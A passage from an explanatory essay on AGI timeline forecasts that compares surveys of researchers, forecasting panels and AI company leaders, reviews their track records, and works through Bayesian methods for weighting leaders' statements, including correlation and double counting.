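The largest survey of AI researchers is three years old. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) combined their answers into a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date for a 50% chance was 2060. In early 2026, the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated 2047 as the latest figure from a large survey.

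The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent answers from a standing panel that it surveys every month. The panel, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes experts, members of the public and about 60 superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in past forecasting tournaments. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members are insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

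In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100 and, if it does, expects it around 2050. The median superforecaster gives the same 80% chance and, under the same condition, expects AGI around 2047. The panel made these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

Users of Metaculus, a website that scores its members' predictions, expect AGI much sooner. *Situational Awareness*, a forum post that scores the predictions of the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, cites a February 2026 forecast in which about 2,000 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. It also reports an estimate of about 28% by 2030 from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a very strong record. The post's figures should be treated with some caution, because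 it gives 2040 for the researcher survey, while the published median is 2047.

The trend towards earlier dates has not been perfectly steady. RAND says the Metaculus forecast fell from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. If that is the same question, its users had moved their forecast slightly later by February 2026.

| Forecasters | When they answered | What they were forecasting | Even odds by |
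|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | Late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2047 |
| The same survey | Late 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| Panel experts | April–May 2026 | AGI on sale at a reasonable price | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 2047, if before 2100 |
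| Lifland and colleagues, of the *AI 2027* group | November 2026 | AI able to replace a company's human researchers | During 2027 |

Only the last forecast was made after OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, though the panel did raise a related forecast in the spring. In summer 2025, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Nine months later, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

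### How wording moves the date

The first two rows of the table come from the same survey, but their dates are 69 years apart. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. RAND attributes the later date to the time companies need to adopt a technology, but the survey told people to consider feasibility, not adoption. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from how the questions were worded.

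Even with the same definition of AGI, forecasts can depend on how a survey phrases the question. It can ask for the chance of AGI by a given year, or for the year in which the chance reaches 50%. According to RAND, this kind of difference can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

The panel forecasts the year in which most of its members will agree that an AI meets a demanding standard. The AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An AGI that OpenAI used only internally, or that cost more than this to run, would therefore not count.

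The headline date of 2050 also leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. The overall chance of AGI therefore reaches 50% at the date by which it has arrived in 62.5% of the remaining cases (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The median expert puts 50% of those cases before 2050 and 75% before 2065, so that date is roughly 2057. The same method puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at about 20%. Combining medians like this is only approximate, but the 2050 date makes the experts sound more confident than they are.

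An earlier result from the panel shows how easily readers can misread a percentage. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and find cures for cancer. But it had asked the experts to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose that description over two slower ones. Someone could answer 23% while being certain that most of the panel would choose a slower description. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that even the "slow" scenario included achievements, such as capable household robots, that many people would not take for granted.

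### Their record so far

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On this question alone, the specialists outscored the superforecasters by 1.9 bits, the unit Greenblatt used to compare himself with Amodei.

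Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on three written tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%.

They did not generally underestimate technology, however. Both groups expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The specialists predicted $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Both also overestimated carbon capture, the specialists by more. The specialists expected more from their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate, so specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 settled questions. Neither group did better than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

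The expert panel repeated the mistake over a much shorter horizon. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. That score overstates how far AI advanced in those weeks, because the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

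The panel's forecast of task length, made in spring 2026, is harder to excuse. Members predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR announced that Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours. Anthropic's staff had been using that model since February, so inside knowledge would have greatly improved this short-range forecast.

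Some outsiders made forecasts for 2025 that were close to the results. Around the start of that year, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people to predict what AI would achieve by its end. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. Half of the forecasters also expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

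| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon updated to 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, soon updated to 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Security competition problems (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
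| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The group's forecasts were nearly exact for mathematics, slightly too high for fixing software and much too low for security. The group also underestimated revenue by almost half, even though it expected faster progress than nearly anyone else. Part of that error came from an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion in a year would still have given only $19 billion.

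The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* collected predictions that nobody can fully score until the year ends. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 contest, has scored her own early. For each of five kinds of work, she had named one task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing in 2026, and a harder one with a 20% chance. By August, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's olympiad, as she had thought likely. AI was furthest ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, but it was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She concluded in Planned Obsolescence that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

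Superforecasters may even have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported in February that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat top human forecasters on its ForecastBench test by 2028. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how the institute summarised the result. In July the institute announced that AI had probably matched the top forecasters, meaning that it could no longer find a statistical difference between them (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). This does not show that AI has beaten them, but well over a year remains before the forecast date.

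### Leaders and outsiders on the same questions

Very few settled questions have forecasts from both a leader and a group of outsiders. The best example concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems including Navier–Stokes. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind, working with mathematicians, was close to solving one, within "a year or year and a half." That August and September, LEAP's expert panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025).

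OpenAI published its solution to Navier–Stokes in September 2026, about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. His statement was wrong about DeepMind, but as a forecast of when AI would solve such a problem, it was about two months early and much closer than the panel's. Panel members who gave high odds often cited Hassabis, so their forecasts were not independent of his. Those who gave low odds mostly ignored his statement or dismissed it as corporate talk.

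Some panel members gave low odds because the prize rules impose a wait of at least two years after publication. The prospect also seemed remote to people who knew the field well. One panel member quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, as saying in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the prize problems. In June 2026, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035, although only 17 people had answered and the question requires publication in a journal.

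| Question | Leader | Outsiders | Who was nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI solve a Millennium Prize Problem? | Hassabis: by about mid-2026 | Panel experts: 10% by 2027 | Leader |
| Will AI be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025? | Musk: "increasingly likely" | AI researchers: 10% by 2027 for a similar standard | Outsiders |
| Will AI write 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2025? | Amodei: yes | Greenblatt: probably not | Outsider |
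| Will powerful AI exist by early 2027? | Anthropic: yes | Greenblatt: about 6% | Not settled |
| Will AI take office jobs by 2030? | Amodei: 10 to 20% unemployment within one to five years | Panel experts: 2% more white-collar jobs | Not settled |

Three settled questions are far too few to show which side forecasts better, and one is not a clean comparison because Greenblatt worked out only afterwards what he would have said about code. The leader did best on what AI could achieve in mathematics, where a proof is enough. The outsiders did better on claims about every kind of thinking, or a whole company's work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster gave a reason to expect this. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, meaning that its abilities grow faster than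 they are put to use. Driverless cars, for example, have to win approval city by city.

A broader comparison is more favourable to the leaders. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders expected it slightly too early. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

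The rule fits the examples above fairly well. Measured by merged code, Amodei's prediction took about three times as long to come close to true as he implied. Hassabis's problem took between 1.1 and 1.7 times as long as he said. Musk made his prediction in December 2024, so the rule would extend his deadline to December 2027. But Todd has long argued that AGI might arrive by 2030. A reviewer who chose different statements, such as Musk's about robotaxis, would also get a less flattering result.

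### What biases outsiders

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecaster and concluded that each had different weaknesses and none was especially reliable.

Good forecasters usually begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. This works well for elections and wars, but it can go wrong when the thing causing the events changes. Many panel members who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem pointed out that people had solved only one in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one solution within *t* years is

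1 − *e*^(−*t*/25).

| By the end of | Chance at the old rate | Panel experts' median for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

For the two earlier dates, the experts' median is almost exactly what someone would get by assuming that AI made no difference. This may be partly coincidence, because individual answers varied widely, and a quarter of the experts gave at least even odds by 2030. But the doubters often argued from base rates, which don't account for AI becoming able to do mathematics.

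Academics may also be attached to their own approaches. Several doubters on the panel argued that AI would need entirely new designs, and some mentioned systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. A researcher who has spent a career on such systems has reason to hope that language models will stall. Yann LeCun has an even clearer interest, since he left Meta in late 2025 to found a company pursuing an alternative to them.

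This bias is hard to find in whole professions, however. The Forecasting Research Institute compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and only 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical, and industry staff were not noticeably more excited, as they should have been if working near the technology reliably produced early dates.

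Safety organisations attract donations, recruits and attention when AGI seems close and dangerous. Three-quarters of entrants in the AI Digest contest thought there was more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction, and many found the contest through a newsletter for readers who already worry about AI. Prominent critics have the opposite interest, because they have built reputations, and sometimes sold books, by claiming that the companies exaggerate. De Neufville, who now thinks AI forecasters are nearly as good as the best humans, works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

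These interests would bias forecasts in different directions, so they cannot easily explain why nearly everyone has recently underestimated AI progress. Forecasters worried about AI underestimated its security skills and revenue, even though faster progress would have supported their case. A simpler explanation is that progress sped up, and forecasters who extended older trends or relied on past frequencies expected too little. If progress now slowed, those who had adjusted for the recent surprises would predict advances too early.

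### Informed outsiders who still disagree

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

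Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil took part in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Part of the ten-year gap may come from definitions, since automating all work could take much longer than matching the best experts. But Patel thinks expert-level AI in every field is more likely than not by 2030, while Erdil thinks something similar is unlikely before 2029. Both are reacting to the same public results, so they disagree mostly about what those results mean.

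Before the breakthroughs in mathematics, Epoch AI identified the main point of dispute, which is how well test scores show whether AI can do a job. Forecasters such as Erdil think high scores are weaker evidence of this than others do, so they can expect scores to rise as quickly as anyone else does and still predict a long wait. An AI proof of a famous theorem should therefore move Patel's date more than Erdil's. Erdil would find it harder to keep his date if there were evidence that AI had taken over a whole occupation.

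Short-term accuracy has not shown which forecasters to believe. In the 2025 contest, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well. In the 2022 tournament, the most accurate short-term forecasters did not share a distinctive view of the long-term risks.

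## How should a forecaster combine leaders' statements with other evidence?

No group of forecasters, inside the AI companies or outside them, has a good enough record on AGI for a listener to simply adopt its date. But a forecaster can still use each group's forecasts as evidence, much as a doctor uses the result of an imperfect test. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, describes how Morris developed this approach in the 1970s. The forecaster starts with an opinion and updates it on other people's forecasts using Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the likelihood ratio.

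For a leader's statement about AGI, the method has five steps:

1. Fix one definition of AGI and one date.
2. Estimate the chance of AGI by that date from evidence that does not depend on the speaker.
3. Estimate the likelihood ratio of the statement.
4. Reduce the ratio if the statement overlaps with evidence already counted.
5. Multiply the odds by the ratio.

All the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative. They show how the method behaves, and nobody has measured them for a real leader.

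### Fixing the question and the starting point

A forecaster has to use the same definition of AGI throughout. Suppose a forecaster takes a starting probability from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which was asked about AI on sale at a reasonable price, and then updates on Altman's forecast of an internal system. The result would not be the probability of either event. A leader who uses a lower standard for AGI than the forecaster will often say "AGI within three years" when AGI in the forecaster's sense is much further away. The statement is therefore weaker evidence, and the forecaster can allow for this when estimating the likelihood ratio.

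The starting probability, or prior, should come from evidence the speaker did not influence, such as trends in what AI can do or outsiders' forecasts. The first example uses a prior of 20% for AGI within three years. That is a little below the 25% chance of AGI by 2029 that Metaculus users gave in February 2026, and well above what the panel's forecasts imply.

Older forecasts have the advantage that leaders' recent statements cannot have influenced them, but they leave out recent progress. For example, the large survey of AI researchers from late 2023 came before most of the leaders' boldest claims and before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

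### When a leader says "within three years"

Suppose a leader says AGI will arrive within three years. The forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance the leader would say this if it were true, and a 60% chance if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the forecaster's prior is 20%, the prior odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, or a probability of about 27%.

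The table compares this eager leader with two others. It also shows what the forecaster should think if the leader has the chance to make the statement and does not.

| Leader (illustrative) | Says it if true | Says it if false | Ratio | Chance of AGI if the leader says it | Chance if the leader does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Says it regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
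| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 38% | 14% |

Even if AGI were three years away, the cautious leader would say so only half the time. That leader's statement is still better evidence than the same statement from the eager leader, because the cautious leader rarely makes it when it is false.

The eager leader's silence is more informative than their prediction. The forecaster expects to hear the prediction 66% of the time, and hearing it raises their estimate of the chance of AGI by 7 points. The other 34% of the time, the leader's silence lowers the estimate by 14 points. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes must cancel out, because otherwise the forecaster could predict the direction of the update and should have made it already. So anyone who raises their estimate whenever an eager leader predicts AGI should lower it substantially if that leader stops.

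The hardest figure to estimate is usually the chance that the leader would say the same thing if it were false. The four credibility tests, such as whether the statement runs against the speaker's interest, help mainly with this estimate.

### When a leader gives a date

Many leaders say how many years away they think AGI is, and the forecaster has to combine that number with their own estimate. Suppose the forecaster's prior is that AGI is 10 years away, give or take 6. Statisticians measure this uncertainty by its variance, the square of the typical error, which here is 36. A leader then says AGI is 2 years away.

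The leader's past forecasts suggest adding 3 years to correct for bias, which makes 5. Even the corrected date could easily be wrong. The leader's judgement might typically be off by 6 years, a variance of 36, and the correction itself by 4 years, a variance of 16. Together these give a variance of 52. The weight on the leader's corrected date is the prior's share of the total variance:

36/(36 + 52) = 0.41.

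The forecaster therefore moves 41% of the way from 10 years to 5:

10 − 0.41 × (10 − 5) ≈ 8 years.

A forecaster who took the leader's statement literally would have said 2. The next table shows how the answer depends on the size of the assumed bias and how well the forecaster knows it.

| Years added for bias (illustrative) | Bias known exactly | Bias uncertain by 4 years | Bias uncertain by 8 years |
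|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 years | 6.7 years | 7.9 years |
| 3 | 7.5 years | 8.0 years | 8.7 years |
| 5 | 8.5 years | 8.8 years | 9.2 years |
| 8 | 10.0 years | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |

In the middle column, each extra year of assumed bias moves the forecaster's estimate about five months later. With an assumed bias of 8 years, the statement has no effect, because a leader with that bias would say 2 years if AGI were 10 years away. The statement would make the estimate slightly later if the assumed bias were 10 years, since such a leader would normally have said that AGI was already here. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same rule for forecasts given as probabilities.

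Todd's rule of thumb is that events take one to three times as long as leaders say. This would add 0 to 4 years to a 2-year forecast, so a correction of 3 years is plausible. But the rule comes from short forecasts, and nobody knows whether leaders' errors grow proportionally in longer ones.

The new average of 8 years can make the near-term risk seem to have changed more than it has. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance of AGI within three years rises only from 12% to 14%. The curve has moved earlier, but the additional evidence has also narrowed it.

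Those percentages also include a 4 or 5% chance that AGI has already arrived, which shows that a bell curve is only a rough approximation. A better version would apply the bell curve to the logarithm of the waiting time, which rules out dates in the past and allows for a very long wait. The correction for bias would then multiply the leader's number of years instead of adding to it.

### Several leaders with the same errors

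When one leader predicts early AGI, three more who agree add less evidence than they would if all four made unrelated errors. The leaders watch many of the same trends, hire from one another's companies, and mostly founded or joined those companies because they were optimistic about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

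Statisticians describe this overlap by a correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if one leader's error is no guide to another's and 1 if they always make the same error. Kahn's model shows that *N* equally accurate forecasters are worth

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four leaders and a correlation of 0.8, this is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

Adding more leaders hardly helps, because the formula's result can never exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand leaders would be worth only 1.25 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

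The table uses the first example again, but with four eager leaders who all say that AGI is within three years. Each statement alone would have a ratio of 1.5.

| Correlation (illustrative) | Independent leaders that four are worth | Most that any number could be worth | Chance of AGI within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | No limit | 56% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 32% |
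| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

A forecaster who ignored the overlap would therefore think AGI within three years more likely than not, when the right answer might be 29%. Even a modest correlation makes a large difference. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* likewise finds that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to dependence. The exact figure matters much less once the correlation is above about 0.5. Leaders disagree about dates, so 0.8 may be too high, but using 0.5 instead would raise the answer by only three or four percentage points.

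When leaders' errors are correlated, hearing more of their dates also adds little. Suppose four leaders all predict AGI in 2 years and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Hearing one of them moves the forecaster's estimate to 8.0 years, and hearing all four moves it to 7.8. Treating the four as independent would move it to 6.3.

Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the leaders share. If each names a date three years too early, their average will be three years too early, however many leaders are included. The forecaster has to estimate that bias separately, for example by comparing leaders' earlier forecasts with what happened.

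### Counting the same evidence twice

Some outsiders, such as the panel members who cited Hassabis on the Millennium Prize Problems, rely on leaders' forecasts. A forecaster who starts from these outsiders' estimates and then updates on the leader's statement counts that statement twice.

*Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) models this situation. Each expert makes a forecast, sees some of the others' original forecasts, and revises before reporting to the decision-maker. The reports therefore depend on who saw whose forecast as well as on what each expert knew.

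Suppose a leader says AGI is 2 years away and three outsiders independently think it is 12. The outsiders then hear the leader's estimate, and each reports the midpoint, 7 years. The average of the four reports is 5.75 years, but the average of the four original opinions is 9.5. Averaging the reports gives the leader's opinion 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

A forecaster who knows how much a leader's statement has already moved outsiders' estimates can avoid counting it twice. Suppose outsiders' estimate of 20% already reflects an eager leader's statement with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Dividing their odds by 1.5 shows that they would otherwise have said about 14%. Updating that figure on the statement once brings it back to 20%, while mistakenly updating the 20% again would give 27%. So if outsiders have already taken the statement into account sensibly, the forecaster can use their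 estimate and ignore the statement.

Usually nobody knows how far the outsiders have moved, because evidence can reach them by several routes. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers. Its preferred method depends on how much AI already speeds programmers up. To estimate that speed-up, Daniel Kokotajlo drew partly on Anthropic's staff survey and partly on a private estimate by Greenblatt. He also partly deferred to Greenblatt and his co-author Eli Lifland on how fast the speed-up is growing.

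This is a sensible way to make one forecast. But a forecaster who then combined Greenblatt's view, Anthropic's survey and the AI Futures Project's forecast would count some of the same evidence two or three times. To avoid this, the forecaster can trace each estimate back to the data and judgements behind it, and count each of those once.

Agreement between methods can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo found it striking that three methods, based on the speed-up, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave nearly the same date. The authors set the inputs before seeing most of the results, which makes the agreement more meaningful. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

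### What a change of date adds

If a leader's bias is stable, it shifts every date the leader gives by the same amount, so it cancels out when the forecaster compares one date with the next. A leader who always names a date five years too early will still move it by the right amount when the evidence changes. The forecaster can therefore learn from changes in the leader's dates without knowing how large the bias is.

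The AI Futures Project applies this reasoning to Anthropic's staff surveys. Reported speed-ups rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the reported gain over working without AI rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. The project thinks staff probably exaggerate, but if they exaggerated the gain threefold in both surveys, the true gain still rose twelvefold, from about 0.08 to 1. The growth rate would be wrong only if the exaggeration changed between surveys. For example, if staff were accurate in the first survey and exaggerated threefold in the second, the true gain rose only fourfold.

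*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* rates the general shift towards earlier AGI dates as a highly robust signal and specific dates as a weak one. The rating measures how consistent and independent the evidence is, not whether the forecasts will turn out to be right. 80,000 Hours also found that every group it reviewed had shortened its estimates, which confirms that the evidence is consistent. But these groups read one another's forecasts, so its independence is more doubtful.

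Before using a leader's new date, the forecaster should ask why it changed. The middle of Hassabis's window for AGI moved about 14 months earlier between June and October 2026. In that period, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and declared that the AGI era had begun. If Hassabis was reacting to the mathematics, the forecaster has probably counted that evidence already. If he was reacting to what rivals said, the change may add little new evidence. The change is most useful to an outsider if it reflects results that only Google DeepMind has seen. A forecaster who guessed that a third of the change came from such results would count about five months of it, before any discount for error.

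A leader's forecast can also change because of a new definition or a new incentive. If a leader starts using an easier test for AGI, or shortens a forecast just before a share sale, the bias is no longer constant, so comparing the old and new forecasts doesn't cancel it out.

Sometimes a leader's predicted date for AGI moves a year later every year. A leader who says "three years" in 2024, 2025 and 2026 has named 2027, 2028 and 2029. If the leader would say "three years" whatever the evidence, each statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the forecaster learns no more from the third than from the first.

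Forecasters have long suspected AI experts of this habit. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions and found that people most often placed AI 15 to 25 years in the future. They also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* disputes that finding, using an edited version of the same data. Even after the correction, Armstrong found that most groups tended to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead, although the data were very sparse.

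A leader can keep pushing back a predicted AGI date and still be honest. If AGI needs a breakthrough that has a 20% chance of happening each year, the expected wait is five years, and it is still five years after a year without the breakthrough. The later date then gives a forecaster no reason to accuse the leader of bad faith, but it also adds no new information, because everyone can see that the breakthrough has not happened.

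By contrast, a leader who keeps the same calendar date as it approaches, as Amodei did between January 2025 and January 2026, provides some evidence. If progress that year had disappointed him, he would probably have named a later date. The evidence is weak because leaders may also keep a date to avoid embarrassment.

### Pooling forecasts and weighting them by accuracy

The simplest way to combine several forecasts is to average them, but whether this works depends on how much information the forecasters share. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives an example in which two people start at even odds and each concludes that something has a 2/3 chance of being true. If they saw the same evidence, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw entirely separate evidence, each piece doubles the odds, so the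 combined odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5.

Researchers use the term "extremizing" for pushing an average further from the starting point in this way. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing and forecasts from widely different sources need a great deal. AI leaders are much closer to the first case. The forecaster should correct their average for bias but should not become more confident than the average just because the leaders agree. Agreement between a leader and a sceptical economist who reached the same date from different evidence would deserve more weight.

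More elaborate methods try to give each forecaster the right weight. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), under certain assumptions the best weights depend on how much the experts' information overlaps. Kahn tested several methods on simulated questions with ten experts. Treating the experts as independent worked well when they were, but performed much worse as the correlation and the number of experts grew. Simple averages did worse than Kahn's model at low correlations and about as well at a correlation of 0.5. Kahn also notes the common view that simple averages usually beat complicated models, which need more past data than human experts can normally provide.

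AGI forecasters have very few settled predictions, so it is hard to weight them by their track records. RAND's review finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight AI researchers should get compared with skilled forecasters, who know less about AI but more about forecasting.

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 shows how much evidence one result can provide. Redwood Research attributed a probability of 50% to Anthropic, while Greenblatt's own estimate was 6%. If the forecast fails, the likelihood ratio in favour of Greenblatt is 0.94/0.5, or about 1.9. If it comes true, the ratio in favour of Anthropic is 0.5/0.06, or about 8. A failure should therefore lower Anthropic's credibility somewhat, whereas a success should raise it greatly. Anthropic's wording could also mean 25%, which would reduce the ratio after a failure to about 1.25, so a company loses less credibility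 for a wrong forecast when it does not state its probability.

Past accuracy can also show how far to trust a leader's stated confidence. Suppose the forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance and an unbiased leader says 60%. In Kahn's model, a leader whose confidence has matched the evidence gets full weight, so the forecaster would adopt 60%. An overconfident leader might get a weight of one half, which would move the forecaster halfway from 20% to 60% on a log-odds scale, to 38%.

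Weights become less intuitive when forecasters are both correlated and unequally accurate. *Combining Overlapping Information* reports that shared information can have surprising effects. For example, suppose leader A's forecasts are typically off by 4 years and leader B's by 6, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. If A predicts AGI in 5 years and B predicts it in 2, the combination with the smallest expected error is about 5.7 years, which is later than either forecast. The two leaders tend to err in the same direction, but B errs by more, so B's earlier date suggests that A's is also too early.

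This answer is correct if the assumptions are exactly right, but it changes a lot when they are wrong. For example, at a correlation of 0.5, the combined estimate would be about 4.6 years. With so little data on AI leaders, a forecaster would usually do better to correct for obvious biases, average the estimates of people who share information, and treat the result as one source.

### What if the likelihoods are guesses?

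A sceptic can object that the method only makes guesses look scientific. Nobody has observed how often leaders predict AGI when it is three years away, or how often they do when it is not, so figures such as 0.9 and 0.6 come from judgement. Better statistics will not solve this soon, because there are no past cases of AGI to learn from. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) shows that, without limits on how experts' information overlaps, the number of past cases needed to learn the best combination grows exponentially with the number of experts.

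The figures are guesses, as the objection says, but a forecaster who refuses to write them down is still guessing. Ignoring leaders entirely assumes a likelihood ratio of 1, and adopting their dates assumes a very high one. It is more honest to try a range of plausible ratios and see how much the forecast changes.

| Prior (illustrative) | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
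| 10% | 10% | 14% | 22% |
| 20% | 20% | 27% | 38% |
| 30% | 30% | 39% | 52% |

A forecaster who is unsure of both the prior and the ratio should report something like "between 10% and 50%, probably near 27%". That range is wide, but it excludes near certainty in either direction. In the table, changing the prior moves the result by 25 points when the ratio is 1.5, while changing the ratio moves it by 18 points when the prior is 20%. A forecaster with limited time might therefore learn more by studying what current AI systems can do than by analysing another interview.

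Forecasters can also write down their likelihoods before the evidence arrives, which helps keep them from choosing numbers that suit their existing opinions. In November 2025, for example, Greenblatt wrote that meeting the June 2026 checkpoint would raise the 6% forecast to about 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Others could dispute that figure before the results came in, and Greenblatt could not quietly change it afterward.

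## How should governments use leaders' statements?

Governments have to decide what to do about AGI, while forecasters only have to estimate how likely it is by a given date. Officials sometimes base these decisions on a company leader's words without checking them. The best-documented case comes from the European Union.

### A sentence in a budget speech

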